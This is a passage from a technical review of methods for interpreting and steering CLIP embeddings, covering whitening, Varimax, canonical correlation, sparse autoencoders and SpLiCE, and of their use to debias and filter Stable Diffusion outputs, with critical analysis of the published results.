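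3. Compute the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns, or the highest Varimax value that any rotation of them can reach.
4. Apply a different random rotation to each row and compute the same statistic. Repeat this many times.

If the embeddings have no preferred directions, the statistic should be about the same on the real data as on the scrambled data. Scrambling keeps the length of every embedding, so a wide spread of lengths can't produce a positive result by itself, whereas it can in a test of each coordinate for normality.

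For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the scrambled range. For images of pure noise, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81, and for random vectors 0.55 and 0.60, as they should be when there is nothing to find. (The main text gives the model as ViT-L/14 and the appendix as ViT-B/32.)

The result rules out a round cloud, but it doesn't show that the preferred directions are concepts. Two clusters of photographs would also reject roundness, and Zhao and colleagues use such a mixture as one of their examples. ImageNet has 1,000 object classes, so some clustering is expected. The test also used only images, and captions might give a different result.

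### Decomposing CLIP embeddings with Varimax

Varimax is a rotation method from factor analysis that dates from 1958. For a table of scores y with one row per image and one column per axis, it maximises the sum over columns of

average of y⁴ − (average of y²)²

which is the variance of the squared scores. This is high when each column has a few large scores and many near zero. For example, two images with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.25 for each column. After a rotation by 45 degrees, every squared score is 0.5 and the value is zero.

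Zhao and colleagues keep the k largest singular values, find the rotation R that maximises this quantity for UD, and write

A ≈ (UDR)(VR)ᵀ

The first factor holds each image's scores, and the columns of VR are the concept directions. R cancels in the product, so the approximation is exactly as good as with plain singular vectors.

The rotation step uses UD, not U, so the decomposition leaves out the whitening used in the test. As a result, the steering directions are perpendicular in the original space, after the initial rescaling, but the scores can be correlated. ICA gives uncorrelated scores, but its steering directions may not be perpendicular in the original space. If the singular values are all different, only the singular vectors give both perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores.

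Using UD also gives more weight to directions with high variance. This makes the axes less sensitive to noise, but a concept that varies little among the images has less influence on the rotation.

Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax finds the true scores, up to order and sign, if the scores are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. They base their claim that the concepts are reproducible on this theorem, not on agreement between repeated fits. Independence is a strong assumption, given what Oyama and colleagues found in word vectors. We can also learn little from the theorem about data that have no true scores.

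Zhao and colleagues find the axes from images alone and use text only to label them. To name an axis, they embed a list of ChatGPT-written descriptions of ImageNet classes and take the ones that score highest on it. The modality gap doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every description's score by the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues compare Varimax axes with plain singular vectors for two of 50 concepts from ViT-B/32. The first axis, which they chose by hand, has photographs of butterflies on flowers and matching descriptions, while the corresponding singular vector mixes furniture with animals. The second axis, which they picked at random, is less convincing. Its photographs show screws, but its descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and screwdrivers. A person might call this axis "thin rods", or might not be able to name it.

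### Removing background concepts

A more practical test used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. CLIP labels each photograph by whether it is closer to "a waterbird" or "a landbird", and it does badly when the background doesn't match the bird. Zhao and colleagues wrote descriptions combining bird types and backgrounds. If the top descriptions for an axis shared a background but named different birds, they treated the axis as a background concept and set its scores to zero.

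| Embedding | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% |

The worst group gains 22.6 percentage points, a figure Zhao and colleagues also give in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. Rebuilding the embeddings from 50 concepts accounts for only 0.9 points of that gain, so nearly all of it comes from deleting the background concepts.

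This shows that some directions in CLIP encode the background but little about the bird. It doesn't show that Varimax was needed to find them, because the comparison doesn't include deleting background directions chosen the same way from the plain singular vectors.

The results on the other two datasets are weaker evidence. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. On iWildCam, which has camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, accuracy tripled from 6.2% to 18.8%. But recall averaged over species was only 0.006, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer (1/182, or 0.0055). The higher accuracy may just mean that CLIP now predicts a common species more often.

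### Pairing image and caption axes

Canonical correlation analysis uses captions to find the axes as well as to name them. *SCoCCA* (March 2026) applies ZCA whitening to images and captions separately, and then decomposes the covariance between the two whitened sets:

Σ_x^(-1/2) Σ_xy Σ_y^(-1/2) = Q_x S Q_yᵀ

Here Σ_x and Σ_y are the covariance matrices of images and captions, and Σ_xy is the covariance between matching pairs. The columns of Q_x and Q_y are the paired axes, and the diagonal entries of S are the correlations between them, from highest to lowest. The concept directions for images are the columns of Σ_x^(1/2)Q_x. Multiplying by Σ_x^(1/2) reverses ZCA whitening, so these columns are steering directions in the original image space.

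The paper motivates this by splitting CLIP's loss into two parts. For image i, the loss equals

−xᵢ·yᵢ/τ + log [ exp(xᵢ·y₁/τ) + … + exp(xᵢ·yₙ/τ) ]

The first part of the loss rewards similarity between matching pairs, and the second penalises similarity to all the captions in the batch. On whitened embeddings, canonical correlation analysis maximises the sum of xᵢ·yᵢ over matching pairs. This improves the first part but does not account for the second, so the full loss may not fall.

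The link to the loss doesn't determine the axes either. Rotating the whitened images and captions together leaves every xᵢ·yᵢ unchanged. The axes come from an extra requirement, that each image axis correlate with its own caption axis and no other. Suppose that the covariance between whitened images and captions is

[0.6, 0.2; 0.2, 0.6]

with snow on the first coordinate and mountains on the second. The correlations of the matching coordinates add up to 1.2. Canonical correlation analysis replaces the two coordinates with snow plus mountains, whose correlation is 0.8, and snow minus mountains, whose correlation is 0.4. These also add up to 1.2. The pairing is tidier, but the concepts are now mixed.

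Repeated runs on the same data give the same axes because the method solves for them with an exact formula and no random start. On new data, axes with nearly equal correlations can still mix with one another.

### Sparse scores and names from labelled images

To describe a new image x, *SCoCCA* looks for a short list of concepts. With the concept directions as the columns of C, it chooses the scores w that minimise

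½‖Cw − (x − μ)‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_k|)

The second term pushes small scores to exactly zero. The algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the first term and a step that moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This makes the scores sparser but doesn't change the directions.

The names of the directions come from labelled photographs. The main experiment uses 500 ImageNet classes and 500 concepts. *SCoCCA* computes the average image embedding of each class, then assigns each direction to a different class to maximize the total cosine similarity. This partly gives up the aim of finding concepts without choosing them first, since the list of names is fixed in advance. Every direction also gets a name, even if the name fits badly.

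The captions may contribute little more than class labels. ImageNet has no captions of its own, so the text apparently consists of one phrase per class, such as "An image of a beagle". With 500 phrases in 768 dimensions, Σ_y has no inverse, although the derivation requires one. Unless shrinkage preserves some similarities between phrases, whitening makes all the phrases equally dissimilar. The text then only indicates which images share a class, and the method becomes discriminant analysis with many classes. Free-form captions would be a better test of whether language helps find the axes.

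The published comparison includes Varimax. All the scores below are better when higher:

| Measure | SCoCCA, ViT-L/14 | Varimax, ViT-L/14 | SCoCCA, ViT-B/32 | Varimax, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in a class's probability after deleting its concept | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Gain for another class after moving the score to it | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of the rest of the embedding after the move | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
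| Accuracy of CLIP classification with the rebuilt embedding | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Share of the squared scores in the ten largest concepts | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

*SCoCCA* loses little information compared with unmodified CLIP, which reaches an accuracy of 0.75 with ViT-L/14 and 0.63 with ViT-B/32. It also replaces one class with another more reliably than Varimax and changes the rest of the embedding less.

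But some of the difference could come from the class labels rather than from whitening. *SCoCCA* learned its directions from images paired with class phrases, and a classifier trained on the same classes produced the first two scores. Varimax found its directions without any class information.

The descriptions aren't very short either. Accuracy was highest when about half of the scores were zero, which leaves around 250 active concepts per image. In ViT-L/14, the ten largest scores account for only 30% of the total, so a person who reads only those concepts will miss most of what the embedding contains.

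The directions seem to carry over to other photographs. *SCoCCA* used its ImageNet concepts to search MS-COCO. The top four results for "microwave" clearly showed microwaves, while Varimax returned some pictures of whole kitchens. Whitening is supposed to help separate an object from its usual surroundings, but training on images labelled "microwave" could have the same effect.

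## Does whitening CLIP text embeddings give better control over generated images?

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of whitening on generated images. The closest work is by Azam and Akhtar, whose method for controlling Stable Diffusion whitens CLIP text embeddings as one of several steps. The method's images were much more balanced by gender than the original model's, and half as many were inappropriate. But the method gives whitening a small weight, and Azam and Akhtar don't report results without it.

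### How Azam and Akhtar steer Stable Diffusion

The method covers eleven attributes: male and female; white, Asian and black; young, middle-aged and elderly; and harassment, sexual content and violence. It works as follows:

1. Generate prompts about these attributes automatically and embed them with Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
2. Train a second Transformer, the student, to reproduce these embeddings. The loss is the average squared distance between the encoder's output and the student's.
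3. Whiten the student's output z to get W(z − μ).
4. Blend the two versions into r = αz + (1 − α)W(z − μ).
5. Add the blended vectors to the embedding p of the user's prompt, with one weight γ for each attribute:

p′ = p + γ₁r₁ + … + γ_K r_K

For example, with the prompt "a doctor", a positive weight on "female" should produce a female doctor. Several attributes can have non-zero weights at once.

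A second student network copies the diffusion network, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Azam and Akhtar whiten, blend and add this student's output in the same way, and it gives the best control in the first 30% of the steps. The final image combines the two modules' results, weighted 95% for the text module and 5% for the diffusion module. Oddly, Azam and Akhtar also write in the supplement that higher weights for the diffusion module worked better.

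### Balanced and safer images

To measure gender balance, Azam and Akhtar used WinoBias, a dataset of professions with known gender stereotypes. If N_a of the N images for a profession show attribute a, and there are A possible attributes, the deviation ratio is

Δ = largest value of |N_a/N − 1/A|, divided by (1 − 1/A)

With two genders, this is twice the majority's share, minus 1. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same gender.

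Averaged over 35 professions, the gender deviation Δ fell from 0.67 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.05, compared with 0.31 for the best of four earlier methods. The majority gender's average share therefore fell from about 84% to 53%. In a separate comparison, the deviation for race fell from 0.56 to 0.07.

However, the values in the supplement for 36 professions average 0.12, not 0.05. The choice of professions doesn't explain the difference, because the values for unmodified Stable Diffusion do average the reported 0.67. The supplement also gives two different gender deviations for lawyers, 0.04 in one table and 0.30 in another. An average of 0.12 would still be much better than the earlier methods' results.

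Azam and Akhtar don't explain how they choose the weights γ for each image. One simple way to get balance is to add "female" to half of the images and "male" to the other half. Δ then shows how reliably the vectors change a person's apparent gender, but not whether they change anything else. If each image's gender were instead a fair coin toss, Δ would average about

√(2/(πN))

The average expected by chance is 0.08 for 100 images per profession and 0.05 for about 255. With fewer than about 255 images, an average of 0.05 would be more even than chance, so the genders would have to be assigned deliberately.

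Side effects matter as much as reliability for control, and the evidence on them is a set of example images. When Azam and Akhtar gradually added "female" to "a doctor" in the text embedding, the doctor's clothes also changed noticeably. Making the same change through the diffusion module had a subtler effect.

The safety test used I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. With whitening, the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged fell from 0.41 to 0.20. Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that guides the image away from unsafe content during generation, also reached 0.20, so whitening is not necessary for this level of safety.

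### How much of this could come from whitening?

The method takes the name "concept whitening" from Chen and colleagues, but its printed formula leaves out the rotation that aligns concepts with chosen axes. Whitening also doesn't affect the student's training, because the loss uses only the unwhitened output.

A perfect student would reproduce the text encoder's own embeddings. Without whitening, the text module would then add the embedding of a prompt about women to the embedding of "a doctor". Azam and Akhtar don't test this simple version, and neither the paper nor the supplement includes a comparison with α = 1, the setting that turns whitening off.

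The supplement gives the whitened part a weight of 0.1, so α is 0.9. If W is the ZCA matrix, the blend multiplies an embedding's distance from the mean along a principal axis with variance λ by

α + (1 − α)/√λ

In the running example, these factors are 0.97 along the long diagonal and 1.12 along the short one. They change the average change that goes with snow from (1, 0.8) to (0.99, 0.76), so a step in this direction adds 0.77 units of mountains for every unit of snow, instead of 0.80. Full whitening would reduce this to 0.50.

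But the result depends on the scale of the embeddings. If all the coordinates in the example were ten times smaller, the same α would give 0.65 units of mountains. Azam and Akhtar don't report the variances of their embeddings, so we can't tell how strong their whitening is. They chose the weight by looking at the quality of the images.

They also add the whitened vector directly to the raw prompt embedding, without first mapping it back. This looks like a mistake, but mapping it back would undo the whitening completely:

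W^(-1)W(z − μ) = z − μ

Whitening therefore has an effect here only because the return map is left out. Omitting the map may partly separate correlated concepts, as in the snow example, but it also adds the weak directions, and any noise in them, at their amplified size.

Estimating W is also a problem. The supplement describes computing the mean from a batch of prompts but doesn't give the batch size. If the covariance matrix also comes from one batch, that batch needs more than 768 vectors for the inverse to exist, and a single prompt supplies only 77.

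So the improvement in gender balance is probably real, but there is little reason to think whitening caused it. A direct test would compare α = 1 with α = 0.9 using the same prompts and random seeds, preferably with the diffusion module switched off.

### Opposite images show the value of centring

Betser and colleagues provide more striking pictures. They used UnCLIP, an image generator that takes a pooled CLIP image embedding as its input, and moved embeddings around a circle. Starting from an embedding e₁ and turning by an angle ω towards e₂ gives

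e(ω) = [sin(θ − ω) e₁ + sin(ω) e₂] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between e₁ and e₂. At ω = θ the result is e₂, and larger angles continue past it. In the whitened space, the generator produced sensible images all the way round. In the raw space, it mostly produced noise outside the stretch between the two starting images.

At 180 degrees the formula gives −e₁, whatever e₂ is. Betser and colleagues call the picture generated from this point the opposite image. They made opposites of the MS-COCO validation images in both spaces and compared their pixel statistics with those of the original photographs:

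| Images | Saturated pixels | Entropy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 4.2% | 7.3 | 222.3 |
| Opposites in the whitened space | 6.4% | 7.2 | 215.9 |
| Opposites in the raw space | 55.5% | 4.8 | 156.7 |

Saturated pixels are within 1% of the darkest or brightest possible value. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, and total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. By all three measures, the whitened opposites, unlike the raw ones, look like natural photographs.

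But this result doesn't depend on whitening. If x is the raw embedding, its opposite in the whitened space is −W(x − μ), and mapping this back gives

W^(-1)[−W(x − μ)] + μ = 2μ − x

The whitening matrix W cancels out, so centring alone would produce the same embedding and picture. The raw opposite, −x, fails because it also reverses the large offset that all image embeddings share, which puts it far from the embedding of any real image. The experiment shows that the cloud of embeddings is symmetrical enough for reflection through its centre to produce a plausible embedding, but not that removing correlations helps.

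Whitening affects the other points on the circle only by changing θ. After mapping back, every point is still the mean plus a combination of x₁ − μ and x₂ − μ. For two unrelated images, θ is close to 90 degrees in both the centred and the whitened space, so the two paths should be nearly the same.

Whitening may be more useful for keeping an edited embedding within the normal range. Betser and colleagues generated an image from an embedding, embedded that image, and repeated this many times. The pictures soon degraded into noise. When they rescaled the whitened embedding to a length of √768 in each round, the content still drifted, but the pictures stayed reasonable. In the original space, this rescaling only moves the embedding towards or away from the mean. Whitening determines how far it moves, and a comparison with rescaling the centred embedding would show whether whitening gives better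 results.

These experiments all use pooled image embeddings, so the results may not carry over to editing Stable Diffusion's prompts.

### Equal steps in one space are unequal in the other

A step u in the whitened space becomes Σ^(1/2)u in the raw space. Along a principal axis, this multiplies the step's length by the standard deviation of the caption embeddings on that axis, so equal whitened steps become longer along high-variance axes than along low-variance ones.

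Equal steps in whitened space move an embedding by the same number of standard deviations in any direction, so no direction takes it much further out of the normal range than another. This is often what we want, and equal steps in the raw space don't have this property.

However, equal whitened steps don't add equal amounts of different concepts. Suppose an axis records only whether a caption mentions a concept, and a share p of captions do. Going from absent to present then takes

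1/√(p(1 − p))

standard deviations. This is 2 for a concept in half of the captions and about 10 for a concept in 1% of them. A whitened step of length 2 would add the common concept completely but only a fifth of the rare one. It's better to set the step size from matched captions with and without each concept.

Another complication is that the image generator can be more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured this with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. They changed the embedding of one word, such as "cat" or "car", and used DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare the images before and after. Steps in random directions gave average distances of 0.07 to 0.10. Steps of the same length in directions chosen for their effect on the image gave 0.22 to 0.29, about three times as much.

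For small steps, let J be the matrix that describes how the generator's output responds to the embedding. A raw step δ changes the output by about Jδ, so a whitened step u changes it by a squared amount of

uᵀΣ^(1/2)JᵀJΣ^(1/2)u

Small whitened steps of equal length change the image by the same amount in every direction only if JᵀJ is proportional to Σ^(-1), where J is the generator's Jacobian and Σ is the covariance of the caption embeddings. The generator would have to be most sensitive in the directions where captions vary least, and nothing in its training ensures this. Whitening scales steps by how much captions vary, so equal steps can still differ in how much they change what a person sees in the picture.

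### Directions from the generator's gradients

Skierś and colleagues find their directions from the generator itself. They take two images made from the same prompt, add noise to the first, and let the generator predict the clean picture. Then they compute how the word's embedding would have to change to bring this prediction closer to the second image. With f for the prediction and z₂ for the second image, both in the generator's compressed image format, the gradient is

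g = 2Jᵀ(f − z₂)

The factor Jᵀ removes differences that the embedding can't control. Repeating the calculation for 10,000 pairs gives 10,000 gradients for each word. Skierś and colleagues reduce the gradients to a small set of directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

A vision-language model judged what had mainly changed in 300 image pairs per method. It chose the intended attribute in 97.7% of pairs with the sparse autoencoder, 96.7% with principal components, and 94.0% with SliderSpace, which uses the principal axes of CLIP embeddings of generated images. Unwhitened CLIP axes are already fairly clean by this measure, so whitening has little room to improve on them. However, these directions still need names, and they may not include the concept someone wants.

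*Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li et al., 2024) starts from a named concept instead and finds a direction for it in the bottleneck, the narrowest layer of the diffusion network. Li et al. generate images of, say, women, add noise to them, and have the network remove the noise using a prompt that doesn't mention gender. They train only a vector added at the bottleneck, which has to supply the missing concept for the network to reconstruct the images.

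Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025) object in *RespoDiff* that this gives only indirect guidance and doesn't protect the rest of the image. They train two modules at the bottleneck. The first makes the network's prediction for "a person" match its prediction for "a woman" on the same noisy image. The second keeps the combined result close to the original prediction for "a person". The two goals conflict because a perfect second module would cancel the first, so the balance between them depends on details of the training.

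Working on text embeddings has a practical advantage over both methods because many generators use the same few text encoders. *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* points out that newer generators such as FLUX don't have this kind of bottleneck, so methods built for the bottleneck can't be applied to them directly.

### Sparse autoencoders on text representations

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The autoencoder learns 3,072 directions for 768-dimensional vectors and uses at most 32 of them at a time. Unlike whitened axes, these directions can be correlated, and there are four times as many of them as dimensions.

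To steer an embedding x, they embed a description of the concept, such as a list of words for nudity, and compute

x′ = x + λ D h

where h contains the 32 active values for the description and the columns of D are the learned directions. A negative λ removes the concept. This has the same form as Azam and Akhtar's text module: both add a processed embedding of the concept to the embedding of the prompt. One could put whitening, a sparse autoencoder or no processing at all in the same place and compare them directly, but the two papers don't do this.

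Kim and Ghadiyaram do compare their method with that of Li et al. on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images that contained nudity for the I2P prompts, and the average over four sets of prompts designed to get past safety measures. FID measures how far generated images are from real photographs, with lower values being better:

| Method | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts | FID |
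|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.8% | 87.1% | 16.7 |
| Li et al. | 3.77% | 57.1% | 22.2 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% | 18.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.36% | 4.3% | 18.7 |

The sparse autoencoder does best on both kinds of prompts. On the I2P prompts, it has only a small lead over a negative prompt, which tells the generator in words what to avoid. That lead is also slightly overstated, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts and report its lowest score across several layers, sizes and strengths. The lead is much larger on the adversarial prompts, which weren't part of the training.

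Most of the drop in nudity came from the first small step. Nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.59% at λ = −0.1, and to 0.36% at λ = −0.5. Stronger steering can also change things it shouldn't. In one example, adding winter to a scene changed the style of a bench.

Azam and Akhtar's results aren't directly comparable, because their I2P scores count several kinds of inappropriate content. But they also tested the method of Li et al. On sexual content, they report a rate of 0.23 for that method and 0.15 for their own, about a third lower. Kim and Ghadiyaram's rate for nudity is about 90% lower than that of Li et al. This larger reduction favours the sparse autoencoder, although differences between the tests could account for part of the gap.

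*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* is the nearest comparison for gender balance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings of 257,478 short biographies. For each of 28 professions, they subtracted the average sparse description of women's biographies from that of men's. They then moved a prompt's embedding a small distance in the opposite direction to this difference. As printed, the formula shifts every profession towards women, which should reduce the imbalance for mechanics but worsen it for nurses.

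Wu and colleagues measured the majority gender's average share across 83 professions, which fell by over 6% in SDXL. If this means percentage points, Δ fell by more than 0.12, since Δ is twice the majority's share minus 1. Azam and Akhtar reduced Δ by 0.55 or 0.62, depending on which of their averages is right. But Wu and colleagues generated only ten images per profession. Even if a fair coin toss decided the gender in each image, the majority share would average 62% and Δ would average 0.25, so their test couldn't have shown an average Δ close to zero unless the genders were assigned deliberately.

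## How well do the axes match human concepts when tested against other methods?

No published study seems to have asked people to judge the ZCA axes of CLIP text embeddings. The closest evidence is the automated test on word vectors, in which ZCA axes came last. Researchers have more thoroughly tested other ways of splitting CLIP embeddings into concepts, but mostly on images and seldom on the same tasks.

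### Measuring whether an axis matches a concept

People can also take the intruder test from the word-vector study, in which they pick out the word that doesn't belong among an axis's top words. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports such a test with five words per question, so guessing is right 20% of the time. People found the intruder 42% of the time on ICA axes, about 11 percentage points more often than on the original word2vec axes. A language model doing the same task found 467 intruders on average with ICA axes and 274 with PCA axes. The PCA result was slightly worse than the result with the original axes.

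The result depends on the choice of intruder word. Oyama and colleagues require the intruder to be in the top 10% on some other axis, so it tends to have a clear topic of its own and is easier to spot. People also see only the top few words, so an axis can pass even if the words further down have a different meaning.

Automated tests use a similarity measure instead of human judges. One such measure for images is the monosemanticity score, a weighted average of the cosines between the images that activate a neuron or direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares this score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of neurons. When the CLIP-based scores of two neurons differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with the score in only 55% of cases. Agreement was 81% for differences of 0.1 to 0.2, and at least 93% for larger ones.

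Cosines in CLIP start from a high base, though. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found an average cosine of 0.52 between images in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Monosemanticity scores were higher with CLIP too. Whitening removes this advantage, so it can make an axis look worse. If the top images on an axis have an average cosine of 0.70 in raw CLIP, centring alone lowers it to about

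(0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.38

A fair comparison of axes before and after whitening needs a separate model to judge similarity for both.

Filus and Pokuciński count active directions instead of using cosines. For two images, they divide the number of directions active in both by the number active in at least one, then average this over pairs of images that activate the direction in question. This measure suits sparse autoencoders but not whitened axes, because it counts a direction as active when it exceeds its average value, which a whitened coordinate does about half the time. Two unrelated captions would score about 1/3, far above the 0.05 to 0.12 of some mixed-up autoencoder directions.

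A stricter test is to have one person name an axis from some of its captions and another use that name to predict which new captions will score highly on that axis. This reveals vague names, but it can distinguish concepts that usually occur together, such as snow and mountains, only if some of the new captions mention just one of them.

Labelled captions can show how well a single axis separates captions with a concept from those without it, but choosing the best of many axes inflates the score. With 20 snowy captions and 20 others, the AUC of an axis unrelated to snow has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0.5. The best of 768 such axes will typically reach about 0.8 if either end can count as the snowy one. The axis should therefore be chosen on one set of captions and tested on another.

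Finally, one can change an axis and measure what else changes. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEVI*, using a small CLIP model trained on pictures of digits with six known attributes. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 26 directions, each fixed to the text embedding of one attribute value. The "swelling" direction had an AUC close to 1 for swelling and 0.5 for unrelated attributes. Setting the three directions for line thickness to zero reduced accuracy on thickness to near chance but left accuracy on the other five attributes close to its original level. This test covers only labelled attributes, and ordinary captions involve far more than six.

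### Controls for a claim about whitened axes

An axis could do well on all these tests for reasons unrelated to whitening. Five controls would help to rule these out:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Closest published use |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations of the same whitened embeddings | Any axes would do as well | Zhao and colleagues, but to detect structure, not to test named axes |
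| Raw and centred embeddings | Removing the offset was enough | Park and colleagues (centring only), on language models |
| PCA axes | The main directions of variance were enough | Zhao and Li, on CLIP |
| Shuffled labels | The match is a coincidence | Park and colleagues, on language models |
| A second corpus | The axis reflects one set of captions | Betser and colleagues, for normality only |

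No study of CLIP axes seems to have run all five checks. Zhao and Li come closest by including PCA axes and a second model, but they report no results for random rotations or shuffled labels on CLIP.

Random rotations are the most informative control for ZCA, whose rotation has no known connection with concepts. Suppose 5% of captions mention snow, and after whitening their mean embedding is 4 units from the mean of the rest. The best direction then separates the two groups almost perfectly. A randomly rotated axis captures only a small part of this distance, but the best of 768 such axes typically has an AUC of about 0.63. A ZCA axis would need an AUC clearly above 0.63 to count as a snow axis.

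Applying the same random rotation to all the embeddings preserves any preferred directions, so it can test whether a particular set of axes aligns with them. Zhao and colleagues rotate each image's embedding separately, which destroys those directions, so their method tests something else.

PCA can be a strong baseline because some of its axes also match human concepts. *LiteEmbed* (2026) finds that the first principal axis of CLIP text embeddings separates broad categories such as cats and cars, and the fourth separates finer ones such as breeds. Later axes may be less useful, since *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) suggests that they are noisy for CLIP embeddings of faces. Using ICA limited to 10 to 20 directions, *CLIP2StyleGAN* found directions it could label "Elder/Grandma" and "Surprised/shocked/excited".

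*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) uses both random directions and shuffled labels as controls, though not on CLIP. The direction that predicted the labels carried 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, more than any of 500 random directions. Removing a direction learned from shuffled labels left the predictions largely unchanged. The shuffled-label control would still work after whitening, but the variance comparison would not, because every direction would carry the same variance.

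*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* combines ZCA whitening with permutation tests. It runs each bias test before and after whitening, with 100,000 permutations each time, and records which results stay significant, lose significance or become significant. The same design would work for testing concept labels on CLIP axes.

### Sparse sums of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) start with named concepts instead of finding directions and naming them afterwards. They embed the 10,000 most common words from the captions of a large image collection, centre the word and image embeddings separately, and rescale them to length 1. They then describe each image as a sparse sum of word vectors, using the same kind of penalty as *SCoCCA* but allowing no negative weights. This usually leaves 15 to 30 words per image.

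Bhalla and colleagues compared the words with 10,000 random vectors and with dictionaries learned from images or captions. The learned dictionaries rebuilt the embeddings more accurately, but the words were much better for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. On CIFAR-100, fewer than five words per image gave accuracy similar to CLIP's own. When searching for images by text, recall fell by about 15% even with around 50 words per image.

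Reconstruction scores also need a baseline. Zhao and colleagues report that their Varimax concepts reconstruct ImageNet embeddings with a higher cosine similarity than SpLiCE does at comparable numbers of concepts. But if two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.47, as Liang and colleagues found, the mean image vector has an average cosine similarity of √0.47 ≈ 0.69 with an image, so a method could score 0.69 by returning that vector for every image, without using any concepts.

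Zhao and colleagues also prove that a fixed dictionary leaves an unavoidable error if no linear combination of its vectors can reproduce the true concepts. This probably doesn't apply to SpLiCE, because its 10,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions. SpLiCE's error must come from using only a few words for each embedding and allowing no negative weights.

To test control over individual concepts, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses to zero in the representations of face photographs. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, halfway to the 0.50 expected from guessing, while its accuracy on gender barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. Some information about glasses remained, possibly because other words also carry it.

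SpLiCE also works on text. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses it to compare text embeddings before and after prompt tuning, but doesn't test the effect of changing the weights.

### Text labels for attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, look inside the image encoder. Its final embedding is a sum of contributions from its layers, and most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. Each of these consists of several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and every head adds its own vector to the sum. These vectors live in the space that images share with captions, so Gandelsman and colleagues can label them with text. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works on one head at a time:

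1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. Take the inner product of each contribution with every description in a large pool, and choose the description whose scores vary most.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then repeat.

For some heads, the chosen descriptions share a theme, such as shapes, colours, counting or places. The list for the shapes head begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval.

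Step 3 makes the directions perpendicular but makes the later labels less exact. As with Cholesky whitening, the result depends on the order of the directions. The third direction in the shape head is the embedding of "an oval" minus whatever it shares with the arch and the triangle, and the remainder may not represent an oval well. TextSpan describes single heads of the image encoder, so it would need changes to label the axes of caption embeddings.

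The Waterbirds dataset allows a rough comparison between Varimax and removing attention heads. Removing heads associated with the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 48% to 73%, a gain of 25 points. Deleting the background concepts found by Varimax raised it by 22.6 points. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP with different starting accuracies, so the small difference in gains is weak evidence that either method works better.

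### Learned projections onto named concepts

The best shared benchmark comes from Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. They start with a matrix Φ whose columns are CLIP embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers", and train a matrix A that stays close to Φ while reproducing CLIP's class probabilities. An image x and a class caption y then have the score

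(Aᵀx)·(Aᵀy) = xᵀAAᵀy

which is a sum of one term per phrase. The largest terms serve as the explanation.

Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes in each dataset and held out the rest. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training classes and the held-out classes, and the processing time per image. Z-CBM is another method that rebuilds embeddings from a large bank of concepts.

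| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CUB (birds) | ImageNet-1k | Places365 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.408 | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.362 | 5.8 ms |
| Learned projection | 0.403 | 0.682 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 0.352 | 5.9 ms |
| Z-CBM | 0.365 | 0.585 | 0.189 | 0.462 | 0.357 | 542 ms |
| SpLiCE | 0.270 | 0.389 | 0.070 | 0.300 | 0.282 | 339 ms |

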